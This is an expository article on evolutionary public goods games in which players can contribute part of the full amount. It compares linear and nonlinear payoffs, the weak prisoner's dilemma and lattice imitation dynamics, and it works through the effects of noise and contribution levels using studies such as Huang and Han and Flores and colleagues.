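# Partial cooperation in evolutionary public goods games: when intermediate contributions outcompete full cooperation and defection

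## The public goods game and what it means to contribute partly

A public goods game is a model of a group whose members can contribute to something that benefits all of them, including those who contribute nothing. Economists run it in the laboratory with real money, and biologists use it to study how cooperation can survive natural selection. People who hunt large animals together face this situation, because each would rather leave the dangerous part to the others. Yeast cells face it too, because some secrete an enzyme that breaks down food around them, and cells that make no enzyme can eat that food as well.

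In the evolutionary version of the game, each player has a behaviour and earns a payoff from it, without having to reason about what to do. Behaviours that earn more become more common, either because the players who have them leave more offspring or because other players copy them. Most of these models allow only two behaviours, contributing everything and contributing nothing. But a hunter can put in less effort and a cell can secrete less enzyme, so some researchers have let players contribute part of the full amount. Their results disagree, partly because they don't all define a partial contribution the same way.

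### Payoffs in the linear game

In the linear public goods game, n players each have a contribution level s between 0 (nothing) and 1 (everything). The group pools the contributions, multiplies the pool by a factor r, and shares the result equally among all members, whoever gave what. Player i then earns

payoff of i = r × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n − sᵢ

A player with s = 1 is a full cooperator, a player with s = 0 is a defector, and anyone in between is a partial cooperator. The game is linear because every extra unit in the pool is worth the same, however much the pool already holds.

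In a public goods game with five players and a multiplication factor of r = 3, each unit put into the pool becomes three, shared equally. The group gains, but the giver gets back only 0.6 and so loses 0.4. Each player earns 3 − 1 = 2 if all five give their full unit and 0 if nobody gives. If one of the five full cooperators stops giving, the pool holds four units and everyone receives 2.4. The defector keeps all of it, while the other four net 1.4. Had the defector given half a unit instead, the payoff would have been 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2. Each unit given lowers the giver's own payoff by 0.4 no matter what the others do, so a partial cooperator always earns more than the full cooperators in the same group and less than the defectors.

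The conflict between individual and group exists only while r lies between 1 and n. Below 1, contributing reduces the group's total payoff. Above n, each unit contributed returns more than one unit to the giver, so even a selfish player should give. Larger groups also reduce the giver's return. With r still at 3 but ten players instead of five, the giver gets back only 0.3 per unit. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, describe a typical laboratory version, in which six people receive $10 each and the experimenter triples whatever they put into the pool. All six would leave with $30 if they invested everything, but each invested dollar returns only 50 cents to the investor.

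### The two-player game behind most lattice studies

Doebeli and Hauert show that a linear public goods game with n players is equivalent to each member playing n − 1 separate two-person prisoner's dilemmas, in which a cooperator pays a cost to give the partner a larger benefit. For the group of five with r = 3, this means four such games per player, and in each one a full cooperator pays 0.1 to give the partner 0.6.

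Many researchers therefore study pairs instead of groups. They usually use the weak prisoner's dilemma, which Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, adopted from Martin Nowak and Robert May. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns b, the temptation to defect, which is greater than 1. The exploited cooperator earns 0, the same as if they had also defected, which is why the game is called "weak". The game is convenient because a single number, b, sets how hard cooperation is.

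A two-player public goods game is not quite the same thing. With r = 1.6, two full cooperators earn 0.6 each, a defector earns 0.8 against a full cooperator, and the exploited cooperator loses 0.2. Dividing all of these by 0.6 puts them on the same scale as the weak dilemma:

| Payoff to a player who… | Weak prisoner's dilemma, b = 1.33 | Two-player public goods game, r = 1.6, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
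| cooperates with a cooperator | 1 | 1 |
| defects against a cooperator | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| cooperates with a defector | 0 | −0.33 |
| defects against a defector | 0 | 0 |

In the public goods game, the defector's gain above 1 equals the exploited cooperator's loss below 0. The weak dilemma removes that loss, which matters for partial cooperators in particular. In the public goods game, a contribution costs its giver the same amount whoever the partner is. In the weak dilemma, if a player at level s meets a partner at level t and both behave as cooperators in those proportions, the player earns t × [b − (b − 1)s]. The cost of contributing is then (b − 1)st, which shrinks as the partner gives less. A partial cooperator surrounded by defectors therefore bears a cost in the public goods game but none in the weak dilemma, so a result obtained by raising b need not hold in a public goods game with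 a lower r.

### Three things "partial" can mean

The simplest way to contribute partly is to give a fixed share s of the full amount, so a player at s = 0.5 gives half every time. The modeller also has to choose how many steps, m, to divide the range into. With m = 1 players can give all or nothing, m = 2 adds one half, and m = 4 adds the quarters. *Evolution of cooperation with the diversity of cooperation tendencies* (Huang and Han, 2024) uses fixed shares in the weak prisoner's dilemma, treating a player at level s as part cooperator and part defector at the same time.

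Other researchers read s as a probability. A player at 0.5 then gives everything half the time and nothing the other half. EvoLudo, Christoph Hauert's online collection of evolutionary game simulations, includes models of this sort. In both the linear public goods game and the weak dilemma, a player who gives half and a player who gives everything on a coin toss earn the same on average, but they can still fare differently. Suppose a group of five gets its benefit only if the pool reaches 2.5 units. Five players who each give half reach it every time. Five players who toss coins reach it only when at least three give, which happens half the time. Chance also matters when neighbours compare payoffs after a single round, because luck can make a poor behaviour look good.

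The last meaning of partial contribution is a third strategy with its own row in the payoff table, as in the studies of "quasi-cooperators" that Huang and Han contrast with their own approach. When partial contributors give a fixed share, the formula above sets their payoffs. With b = 1.2, a half-contributor gets 1.1 against a full cooperator, 0.55 against another half-contributor, and 0 against a defector. With a separate row, the modeller chooses these numbers and can make the middle option better or worse than any mixture of the two extremes. If such a strategy then does well, its success may come from the chosen numbers and have little to do with moderation.

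### Who meets whom, and who copies whom

The simplest assumption about encounters is a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Cooperators then have no protection. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, write the change in the fraction of cooperators ρ as

rate of change of ρ = ρ(1 − ρ) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff)

In a large well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors have the same co-players on average, so in the five-player game with r = 3 the average payoff of cooperators is always 0.4 lower than that of defectors. If half the population cooperates at the start, fewer than 2 per cent do after ten units of time, and the fraction keeps falling towards zero.

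The usual alternative is a lattice, a grid on which each player interacts only with fixed neighbours, normally the four nearest. The grid wraps around at the edges so that nobody sits on a border. In the public goods game, each player forms a group of five with their four neighbours, and in many versions also joins the groups centred on each of those neighbours.

Lattice models need a rule for how behaviours spread, and most of the physics literature uses some form of imitation. A player i picks a random neighbour j, compares total payoffs, and copies j's behaviour with probability

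W = 1 / (1 + exp[(πᵢ − πⱼ) / κ])

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the two payoffs and κ is the noise. If the two earn the same, W is one half. With κ = 0.1, a neighbour who earns 0.1 more gets copied about 73 per cent of the time, one who earns 0.1 less about 27 per cent, and one who earns 0.5 more almost always. Raise κ to 1 and the neighbour with the 0.1 advantage gets copied only 52 per cent of the time. As κ approaches zero players copy only those who do better, and as it grows very large they toss a coin. Low noise makes fine distinctions visible, which matters once players can choose between levels as close as 0.75 and 0.875.

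Cooperators can survive on a lattice because they end up next to each other. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.2, a full cooperator on the straight edge of a large cooperating block has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector just outside touches one cooperator and earns 1.2, so it will almost certainly switch if the two compare payoffs, and the block grows by one player. But the new cooperator sticks out from the edge, has only one cooperating neighbour, and earns 1. The defectors on either side of it touch two cooperators each and earn 2.4, so they can take the position back. This fits what Szabó and Tőke report from Nowak and May's earlier simulations, where cooperators advance along straight borders and defectors gain along ragged ones.

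How much clusters protect cooperators depends heavily on the details of the model. At κ = 0.1, Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators on a square lattice die out once the cost of cooperating exceeds about 2.1 per cent of the net benefit. Their payoffs are those of the rescaled two-player public goods game, where this threshold corresponds to r of about 1.96 and the dilemma disappears at r = 2. Szabó and Tőke used the same noise but the weak dilemma, and found that cooperators survive up to b of about 1.85. That threshold is high largely because each player in their model also plays against itself, which earns a cooperator one point and a defector nothing.

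Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, studied groups of five by placing players on a random network where each has four neighbours. Without noise, cooperators survived once r passed 2.5, and this threshold moved towards 5 as noise increased. In the example with r = 3, cooperators therefore persist on the noiseless network but vanish when the population mixes freely.

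Clustering does not help cooperation in every game, though. In the snowdrift game, a player whose partner does nothing is better off doing the work alone. Doebeli and Hauert report that local interaction reduces cooperation in this game except when the cost of cooperating is small. Players do best by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so compact blocks of cooperators do not form.

### Testing a level with a rare mutant

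Imitation only copies contribution levels that someone already holds, so in a simulation without mutation, a level that disappears never returns. Biologists more often study what happens when new levels keep appearing in small steps. They start with a population in which everyone contributes x, introduce a single mutant who contributes y, and work out whether the mutant's descendants increase while they are still rare. The growth rate of these descendants while rare is the mutant's invasion fitness. In the well-mixed five-player game with r = 3, the mutant's payoff differs from everyone else's by −0.4(y − x), so any mutant who gives less than the others spreads and any mutant who gives more dies out.

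With other payoffs, there may be a contribution level x* at which mutants that contribute slightly more or slightly less do as well as everyone else, to a first approximation. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two conditions that such a level has to meet.

An intermediate contribution level x* can be checked for two kinds of stability. It is convergence stable if evolution approaches it in small steps from both sides. For this to happen, more generous mutants must be able to invade a population just below x*, and less generous mutants must be able to invade one just above it. The level x* is evolutionarily stable if no mutant can invade once everyone contributes that amount.

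The answers are independent of each other, which is easy to miss. Let the growth rate of a rare mutant be (y − x) × [p(0.5 − x) + q(0.5 − y)], an invented function whose special level is x* = 0.5. Different values of p and q give three quite different kinds of middle:

| Rare mutant | p = 1, q = 1 | p = 3, q = −1 | p = −3, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives 0.5 where everyone gives 0.4 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
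| gives 0.3 where everyone gives 0.4 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| gives 0.6 where everyone gives 0.5 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| gives 0.4 where everyone gives 0.5 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With p = 1 and q = 1, a population at 0.4 moves up to 0.5 and stays there. With p = 3 and q = −1, it also moves up to 0.5, but then both more and less generous mutants can spread, and the population splits into high and low contributors. This is called evolutionary branching. With p = −3 and q = 1, a population exactly at 0.5 would resist every mutant, but one that starts at 0.4 moves down and one that starts at 0.6 moves up. Such a level is called a repellor, and the outcome depends on where the population starts. Luo and colleagues add the case in which there is no special level, as in the linear game above, and contributions move to one end of the range.

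The usual calculation for evolutionary stability considers only mutants whose contributions are close to x*, so a level that passes it can still be invaded by a mutant who contributes nothing. A lattice simulation that starts with every level from 0 to 1 is a stricter test in this respect, so the two methods may give different results.

### Two ways to count cooperation

When everyone gives all or nothing, the fraction of players who cooperate equals the average contribution. With partial contributions the two differ, so Huang and Han track both the share of contributors (players with s above 0) and the average contribution (the mean of s over the whole population). The average is lower than the share unless every contributor gives everything.

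Suppose a group of ten players has five full cooperators, who contribute 1 each, and five defectors, who contribute nothing. The share of contributors is 50 per cent and the average contribution is 0.5. If eight of the players later contribute 0.5 each and two contribute nothing, the share of contributors rises to 80 per cent but the average contribution falls to 0.4. Cooperation has then increased by the first measure and decreased by the second.

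In a linear public goods game, the total contribution is a better guide to how well the players are doing than the share of players who contribute. A group's total payoff is (r − 1) times its total contribution, where r is the multiplication factor. If ten players form one group with r = 3 and their total contribution falls from 5 to 4, their combined earnings fall from 10 to 8, even if three more of them now contribute. The share of contributors still shows how many players have stopped free-riding completely, but a claim that partial contribution "promotes cooperation" means little unless it specifies which measure increased.

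### Five answers

Researchers who have let players contribute partly have come to five different conclusions about what follows.

- Luo and colleagues find that when returns are linear, contributions evolve to the maximum or to nothing, and no level in between lasts.
- Huang and Han find that offering players more levels between nothing and everything lets cooperation survive a higher temptation to defect.
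- When each further unit adds less benefit than the one before, Luo and colleagues find instead that a population can settle at a middle level and stay there.
- Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, find that players who benefit from their own investments can start out uniform and then split into some who invest a great deal and others who invest very little.
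- Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, find that players who match the others' contributions up to a point, and cut back beyond it, can coexist with full cooperators and keep defectors out.

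## The case that linear returns leave only full contribution and none

All-or-nothing models leave out every contribution level between 0 and 1. If returns are linear, this omission may matter very little, because selection pushes contributions in the same direction at every level until they reach 0 or 1.

### The same push at every level

In the linear game, each unit contributed changes the giver's payoff by r/n − 1, regardless of the contribution level. With five players and r = 3, this is a loss of 0.4 per unit. For a population to settle at a contribution of 0.6, giving more would have to raise the giver's payoff below 0.6 and lower it above 0.6, which is impossible when the change per unit is constant. In a well-mixed population, contributions therefore fall to zero when r is below n and rise to the maximum when r is above n.

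Graded contributions do change how long this takes. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, work out the speed for a large well-mixed group in which players who earn more leave more offspring. When selection is weak,

rate of change of the average contribution ≈ −(strength of selection) × (cost per unit) × (variance of contributions)

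If half the players contribute everything and half contribute nothing, the average contribution is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. If contributions are instead spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is only about 0.0033, so the average at first falls 75 times more slowly. In both cases the average eventually falls to zero, or as close to it as mutation allows.

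Graded and all-or-nothing models are well known to match in populations that mix freely. *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, which studies a game with rewards, cautions that the two kinds of model can give different results when players interact mainly with neighbours.

### Neighbours lower the threshold but leave no middle

Luo and colleagues tested the linear case on a network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. Each player belongs to n = k + 1 groups, one centred on the player and one on each neighbour, and gives the same amount x to each group. Every member of a group receives b/n for each unit in the pool and loses c for each unit they give. Here b is a benefit, not the temptation to defect, and the ratio b/c is the multiplication factor r. At each step a randomly chosen player dies, and the neighbours compete to fill the empty place with an offspring,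 which inherits its parent's contribution. Neighbours with higher payoffs are more likely to succeed.

Offspring settle next to their parents, so mutants tend to live beside other mutants. With four neighbours, each neighbour of a mutant is also a mutant about one time in three, even while mutants are very rare in the population as a whole. Mutants who give more therefore get part of the extra back from each other. Luo and colleagues find that the selection on a population's contribution level is proportional to

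(n + 2)b/n − nc

A player who gives one more unit to each of the n groups loses nc and gets b back directly, so b would have to exceed nc in a well-mixed population. The network adds 2b/n to the return. None of these terms depends on the contribution level x, so the selection pressure is again the same at every level. Contributions rise to the maximum if b/c exceeds n²/(n + 2) and fall to zero if it is lower. For groups of five the threshold is 3.57, compared with 5 in a well-mixed population. For groups of nine it is 7.36, compared with 9, so the network helps less as groups grow.

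Luo and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of the all-or-nothing game on networks gave exactly the same ranges for full cooperation and full defection. This is the best evidence that the simpler model loses little, since adding intermediate contribution levels changes neither the possible outcomes nor the threshold between them.

Their simulations support the direction of the result better than the exact threshold. They put 10,000 players on a square lattice, started them all at nearly the same contribution, and let offspring differ slightly from their parents one time in a hundred. Contributions that started around 0.9 fell to zero at b/c = 2, while those that started around 0.1 rose to the maximum at b/c = 5. The direct return exactly covers the cost at b/c = 5, so the rise must come from the network. But any threshold between 2 and 5 would fit both runs.

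### Two levels on a lattice behave like all or nothing with more noise

Luo and colleagues' players die and leave offspring. In most lattice studies players imitate each other instead, and there the linear payoff formula gives a simple way to compare graded and all-or-nothing contests. Suppose only two levels are present, s and a higher level s′. Every player then gives at least s, and some give s′ − s on top. In a single group, the payoff of player i is

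payoff of i = (r − 1)s + (s′ − s) × (what i would earn if the levels were 0 and 1)

The first term is the same for everyone, so it drops out when two players compare payoffs. The second shrinks all payoff differences by the factor s′ − s. The imitation rule depends only on the payoff difference divided by the noise κ, so shrinking the difference has the same effect as raising the noise. A contest between s and s′ is therefore the all-or-nothing contest at noise κ/(s′ − s). With κ = 0.1:

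| Contest | Difference in contribution | Equivalent all-or-nothing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 against 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 against 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 against 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.51 against 0.5 | 0.01 | 10 |

Half-contributors thus free-ride on the full cooperators they surround, just as defectors free-ride on the half-contributors they surround. Flores, Vainstein and colleagues (2023) derive both steps of this argument in *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*.

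The equivalence is exact only if everyone plays in the same number of groups and only two levels are present. With three levels, subtracting the lowest from all of them leaves defectors and two kinds of contributor, and the formula does not determine which kind wins. The argument also does not apply to the weak prisoner's dilemma, where the cost of contributing depends on what the partner gives.

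### Why a contribution of 0.4 can do best

At first sight Flores and colleagues' own simulations contradict the idea that middle levels are unimportant. They used a square lattice of 100 × 100 players at κ = 0.1, half of them defectors at the start, and ran it for 100,000 rounds of updating. Each player collected a payoff only from the group of five centred on them. In the first set of runs all cooperators gave the same amount c, which could be larger than 1. The multiplication factor that cooperators needed to survive depended on c, and it was lowest at a middle value:

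| Contribution of every cooperator | Equivalent noise | Lowest r at which cooperators survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | about 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | about 4.58 |
| 2 | 0.05 | about 4.8 |

Because all the cooperators give the same amount, the noise argument applies exactly. Only the ratio κ/c matters, and its best value is about 0.25. The best contribution would be 0.2 at κ = 0.05 and 1 at κ = 0.25, and an all-or-nothing model already uses a contribution of 1. The best contribution of 0.4 therefore reflects the chosen noise, and an all-or-nothing model run at several noise levels would have given the same thresholds.

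Some noise can help cooperators in this game because it affects comparisons between similar payoffs more than comparisons between very different ones. If r = 4.5 and each contribution is 1, each contributor in a group adds 0.9 to the payoff of the player at its centre. On the straight edge of a cooperating block, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 2.6, and the defector just outside earns 0.9. Where the border is ragged, a cooperator and a defector may each touch two cooperators, and they earn 1.7 and 1.8. At κ = 0.01, a cooperator who compares payoffs with that defector switches practically every time. At κ = 0.25, the cooperator switches only about 60 per cent of the time, while the defector on the straight edge still switches more than 99 per cent of the time. At κ = 1, the defector on the straight edge also switches less reliably, and the cooperators' advantage fades.

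Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022) had already studied low noise in *Cooperation in regular lattices*. With κ = 0.001, cooperators on the square lattice died out whenever r was below 5, because defectors invaded cooperator clusters more often than those clusters expanded. On a triangular lattice, where a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, cooperators survived from r = 3.5, half the group size of seven. Consistent with this, no intermediate contribution was best on the triangular lattice in the 2023 simulations, because the threshold kept falling as contributions grew.

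The optimum at a middle noise level also disappears from the square lattice when players collect payoffs from all five groups they belong to, which is the more common version of the game. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, measured the lowest r at which cooperators survive over a range of noise levels. When neighbours played in pairs, cooperators did best at a middle noise level, and at very low or very high noise they survived only if r exceeded the group size. When all five groups counted, the threshold fell steadily as noise approached zero. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared groups, which link players who are not direct neighbours and so make the square lattice behave like one with triangles. Yuan and Xia (2014), in *Role of Investment Heterogeneity in the Cooperation on Spatial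 Public Goods Game*, found the same steady fall when all cooperators give the same amount.

In this version, a smaller contribution only adds noise, so partial cooperators need a higher r than full cooperators when facing defectors. Flores and colleagues expect their effect to disappear in this version for the same reason, but they simulated only the one-group version.

Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, found that the share of cooperators on a square lattice could rise, fall, peak or dip as noise increased, depending on r, on whether some players were more influential than others, and on whether all players updated at the same time.

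The results for random networks with four neighbours per player are more puzzling. Szolnoki and colleagues report that in pairwise play the threshold is again lowest at an intermediate noise level, but Takiguchi and Nemoto found it lowest with no noise. The two results should agree, because Takiguchi and Nemoto's game gives each player one group of five, which on such a network is equivalent to pairwise play with r rescaled.

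### When different contributions evolve together

In their second set of runs, Flores and colleagues let cooperators with different contributions compete. Half the players again started as defectors, and the rest were split equally among contributions of 0.5, 1 and 2. A player who copied a neighbour also copied the neighbour's contribution.

Just above r = 4.3, only the cooperators who gave 0.5 survived alongside the defectors. As r approached 4.58, cooperators who gave 1 also survived, although they would have died out against defectors alone. They displaced some of the players who gave 0.5, and the total share of cooperators fell. Flores and colleagues call this parasitism, because the larger contributors survive at the smaller contributors' expense.

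The noise argument explains why this is possible. Against defectors, a player who gives 1 has an effective noise of 0.1 and needs r of about 4.58 to survive. Against players who give 0.5, the effective noise is 0.2 and the player needs only about 4.3. When r is between these two values, players who give 1 lose to defectors but can survive among players who give 0.5. Players who gave 2 showed the same pattern. At r = 4.77, just below the 4.8 they need on their own, an isolated cluster of them died out while a cluster next to players giving 0.5 survived.

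Flores and colleagues also checked the argument by removing the defectors. When some players gave 1 and the rest gave 0.5, the share giving 1 followed the curve for players giving 0.5 among defectors. When some gave 2 and the rest gave 0.5, the share giving 2 followed the curve for players giving 1.5 among defectors, as the argument predicts.

The argument cannot predict some of their results. At r = 4.78, with contributions of 0.5, 1 and 2 and no defectors, players who gave 1 died out, although they could coexist with either of the other two groups alone. Subtracting 0.5 from every contribution turns this into a contest among 0, 0.5 and 1.5, but only a simulation can show which of them survive. When the starting contributions ranged from 0.4 to 5, two sizes survived together with defectors for r between 4.7 and 4.8, and three for r between 4.8 and 4.9. Several contribution levels can therefore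 persist under linear returns in this narrow range of r, which an all-or-nothing model cannot show.

For r below 5, none of the mixtures supported a larger share of cooperators than a population in which every cooperator gave 0.4. This is what Flores and colleagues mean when they conclude that unequal contributions can harm cooperation. Their conclusion concerns the share of contributors, not the average contribution.

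Flores and colleagues also use the optimum to explain an earlier finding. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Heterogeneous Investments on the Evolution of Cooperation*, drew cooperators' contributions at random around an average of 1 and found that a wider spread helped cooperators survive at lower r. Flores and colleagues think that a wide enough spread includes contributions near 0.4, and that the players who make them lower the threshold. This fits their observation that the benefit levels off once the spread is wide.

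### Small steps are a noisy contest

The table of equivalent noise levels also applies to evolution by small mutations. If κ = 0.1 and a mutant differs from everyone else by 0.01, the two compete at an equivalent noise of 10. Takiguchi and Nemoto calculated that when noise is very high on large random networks, cooperators and defectors can no longer coexist, and cooperators take over only if r exceeds the group size. This holds whether players collect from one group or from all of them.

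Together, the two results imply that a population of imitators that starts out uniform and changes in small steps should raise its contributions only if r is above 5, the same threshold as in a freely mixing population. Luo and colleagues' lower threshold of 3.57 therefore depends on their rule of death and replacement.

The all-or-nothing model can therefore mislead here. At r = 4.7 and κ = 0.1, full cooperators survive among defectors in Flores and colleagues' simulations. At the same r and κ, a uniform population of imitators that evolves in small steps should instead evolve towards zero contribution. Both outcomes fit the claim that selection favours the extremes, but cooperation lasts only in the first. The conclusion is less certain for a square lattice than for a random network because, as Takiguchi and Nemoto note, the starting mix matters more than r in two dimensions when noise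 is very high.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that selection acts only between individuals. Ispolatov and colleagues kept payoffs linear but divided the population into groups of about 100, which also played a linear game against neighbouring groups. Groups that did better were more likely to split in two, and one half replaced the worst-off neighbouring group. Contributions fell inside every group, but the average across a 50 × 50 lattice of groups held at 0.59, or at 0.51 when selection inside groups was twice as strong. When the half replaced a random neighbour instead, contributions collapsed even with no selection inside groups.

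These averages show that linear payoffs alone are not enough to drive a population to full contribution or to none. They are not evidence that selection favours a contribution of 0.5 or 0.6, because they combine groups and individuals that give different amounts.

The other assumption is that both returns and costs are linear. For any benefit and cost curves, Luo and colleagues find that selection on the contribution level is proportional to

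(n + 2) × (benefit of one more unit in the pool) − n × (cost of giving one more unit)

When both curves are straight lines, neither quantity depends on how much people already give. Luo and colleagues keep the cost linear throughout because most earlier work does. But the last bit of effort may cost a hunter or a cell more than the first.

Suppose a contribution of x costs x² instead of x, so the marginal cost is 2x. In a well-mixed group of five with r = 4, each unit still returns 0.8 to the giver. Giving more raises a player's payoff as long as 2x is below 0.8, so the population settles at x = 0.4. No mutant can invade there, whether it gives slightly more or nothing. On a network with four neighbours per player, the formula above gives a resting point of 0.56.

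An intermediate contribution can be stable with linear returns if costs rise steeply enough. Curved returns can have a similar effect even when costs are linear. In *Impact of generalized benefit functions on the evolution of cooperation*, Chen, Szolnoki and colleagues (2012) found that populations on a lattice with S-shaped returns could settle on a single intermediate contribution.

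## The case that more contribution levels help cooperation survive higher temptation

The case for the extremes, full cooperation and full defection, assumes that a contribution costs the giver the same whoever receives it. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, the cost shrinks when the partner gives less, which makes partial contribution more useful. Huang and Han's simulations show that this can help cooperation survive.

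### Which levels survive

Huang and Han placed 10,000 players on a 100 × 100 square lattice with four neighbours each, and compared m = 1, 2, 4 and 8. The payoffs are those of the weak dilemma with fixed shares, so a player at level s earns t × [b − (b − 1)s] from a partner at level t. All players update simultaneously by the imitation rule with κ = 0.1, without mutation. Huang and Han repeated each simulation from 50 random starting states and began measuring after 50,000 steps.

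These are the levels of the contributors who survive at low temptation:

| Temptation b | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.02 | 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 1.03 | none | 0.5 | 0.75 | mostly 0.625 |

At a temptation of b = 1.01, the extra contribution levels make no difference because full cooperators win anyway. At b = 1.02 with m = 2, full and half cooperators coexist, and the mean level among contributors is about 0.8, or three full cooperators for every two half cooperators. By b = 1.03 the full cooperators have died out, which ends cooperation in the all-or-nothing game. With m = 2, however, half cooperators survive alone up to about b = 1.08, in falling numbers as b rises. With m = 8, the surviving contribution level keeps dropping as temptation rises, reaching 0.375 at b = 1.07. At this noise level, no contributors survive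 beyond about b = 1.13 for any m.

Coexistence between two contribution levels can be temporary. With m = 8 and b = 1.02, players contributing 0.75 and players contributing 0.875 were both present after 10,000 steps, but only those at 0.875 remained when the simulation ran longer.

### Why the share of contributors goes up and down

The average contribution falls steadily as the temptation b rises, whatever the value of m, but the share of contributors can rise. Adding contribution levels can also lower this share. At b = 1.03, for example, it is highest with m = 2 and, among the simulations with partial cooperators, lowest with m = 4.

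The average contribution equals the share of contributors times their mean level. If the lattice supports an average contribution of 0.3, contributors make up 60 per cent of the population when they give 0.5 each and 40 per cent when they give 0.75 each. Huang and Han use this relation to explain their results. At a given temptation the lattice supports a certain average contribution, so contributors at a lower level must be more numerous to reach it. The share of contributors therefore jumps whenever the survivors switch to a lower level. Between switches it falls, because temptation rises while the level stays the same.

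This also explains why adding more levels eventually stops helping. With m = 2, contributors have to settle for 0.5 at b = 1.03, even if a level near 0.7 would give a higher average. With m = 8, they can come close to the best level, so dividing the range further changes little and the curves for different m then merge.

### Partial cooperators face a weaker temptation

Huang and Han's payoff formula also shows why lower levels survive higher temptation, through a short calculation that goes beyond their paper. Suppose only defectors and players at one level s are present. Two players at level s earn s × [b − (b − 1)s] each. A defector who meets one of them earns s × b, and anyone who meets a defector earns 0. Dividing all payoffs by what two level-s players earn gives 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for meeting a defector, and

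effective temptation = b / [b − (b − 1)s]

for exploiting a cooperator. This is again a weak prisoner's dilemma, but with a lower temptation. At b = 1.08, two half cooperators earn 0.52 each and a defector earns 0.54 against one of them. The defector's advantage is then 3.8 per cent, compared with 8 per cent against a full cooperator. A half cooperator already keeps half of what there is to gain by defecting, so defecting completely adds only the other half.

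The formula can be turned round to find the temptation at which each level should fail. Huang and Han report that full cooperators are extinct at b = 1.04 at every noise level they tried. If an effective temptation of 1.04 is fatal for partial cooperators too, level s should fail when b reaches

1.04s / [1 − 1.04(1 − s)]

Huang and Han also searched across noise levels for the highest temptation that cooperators survive when more levels are available. The lowest level above zero should last longest, so the two sets of numbers can be compared:

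| Steps m | Lowest level above zero | Calculated limit of b | Highest b with reported survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.083 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1.44 | 1.42 |

The calculated and reported limits agree closely. This is a demanding test because small errors in the starting value grow at low contribution levels. If full cooperators had failed at 1.03 instead of 1.04, the calculated limit for m = 8 would have been 1.30. Working backward, the reported limits of 1.08, 1.17 and 1.42 all correspond to an effective temptation of about 1.038.

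### Why half cooperators replace full ones

The calculation so far covers only contests with defectors. Partial cooperators must also beat full cooperators, or the lattice would simply fill with full cooperators and then collapse. They can do so because, among the same neighbours, the player who gives less always earns more. The difference is

(total contribution of the neighbours) × (b − 1) × (difference in level)

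This matters most on ragged borders between clusters, where players from both sides have similar neighbours. Take b = 1.03 and κ = 0.1, and suppose that two adjacent players at different levels each touch two players of either kind:

| Contest | Payoff of the higher contributor | Payoff of the lower contributor | Chance that the higher contributor copies the lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| full cooperator against defector | 2.000 | 2.060 | 65 per cent |
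| full against half cooperator | 3.000 | 3.045 | 61 per cent |
| half cooperator against defector | 1.015 | 1.030 | 54 per cent |

Full cooperators lose ground on such borders to both defectors and half cooperators. Half cooperators lose much less ground to defectors because they give up less than full cooperators do, and because their neighbours give less, which leaves less for a defector to exploit. On straight borders, the higher contributor wins more than 99.9 per cent of the comparisons in all three contests, so half cooperators keep the usual advantage of clustering.

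A full cooperator who meets a defector loses nothing by cooperating, which makes the dilemma between them weak. The dilemma is not weak for the higher contributor when both players contribute something. For example, at b = 1.03, a full cooperator who meets a half cooperator earns 0.5 but would have earned 0.5075 by also giving half. Full cooperators therefore have a disadvantage among half cooperators that they don't have among defectors.

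The effective temptation therefore shows which contribution levels can withstand defectors, but not which of them will win. At b = 1.07, half cooperators withstand defectors in the simulations with m = 2. But when m = 8 adds lower levels, the survivors contribute 0.375.

### Smaller contributions make the same noise matter more

A lower contribution level also shrinks all payoffs, which acts like extra noise, as in the linear game. When players at level s compete with defectors, the effective noise is κ / (s × [b − (b − 1)s]). At κ = 0.1 and b = 1.08, this is 0.19 for half cooperators (s = 0.5).

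As in the pairwise public goods game, more noise helps cooperators, up to a point. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, measured the highest temptation that all-or-nothing cooperators survive at each noise level. On the square lattice, this limit peaks at κ of about 0.32 and falls to 1, meaning no temptation, when noise is close to zero or very high. At the limits in the table above, effective noise would reach 0.32 at κ of about 0.17 for half cooperators, 0.09 for quarter cooperators and 0.055 for those who give an eighth.

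This fits another of Huang and Han's findings, that the more levels players have, the lower the noise at which cooperators survive the highest temptation. They suggest that players need to be more rational to tell neighbouring levels apart when the steps are small. In the calculation, low contributors need low noise even when defectors are their only rivals.

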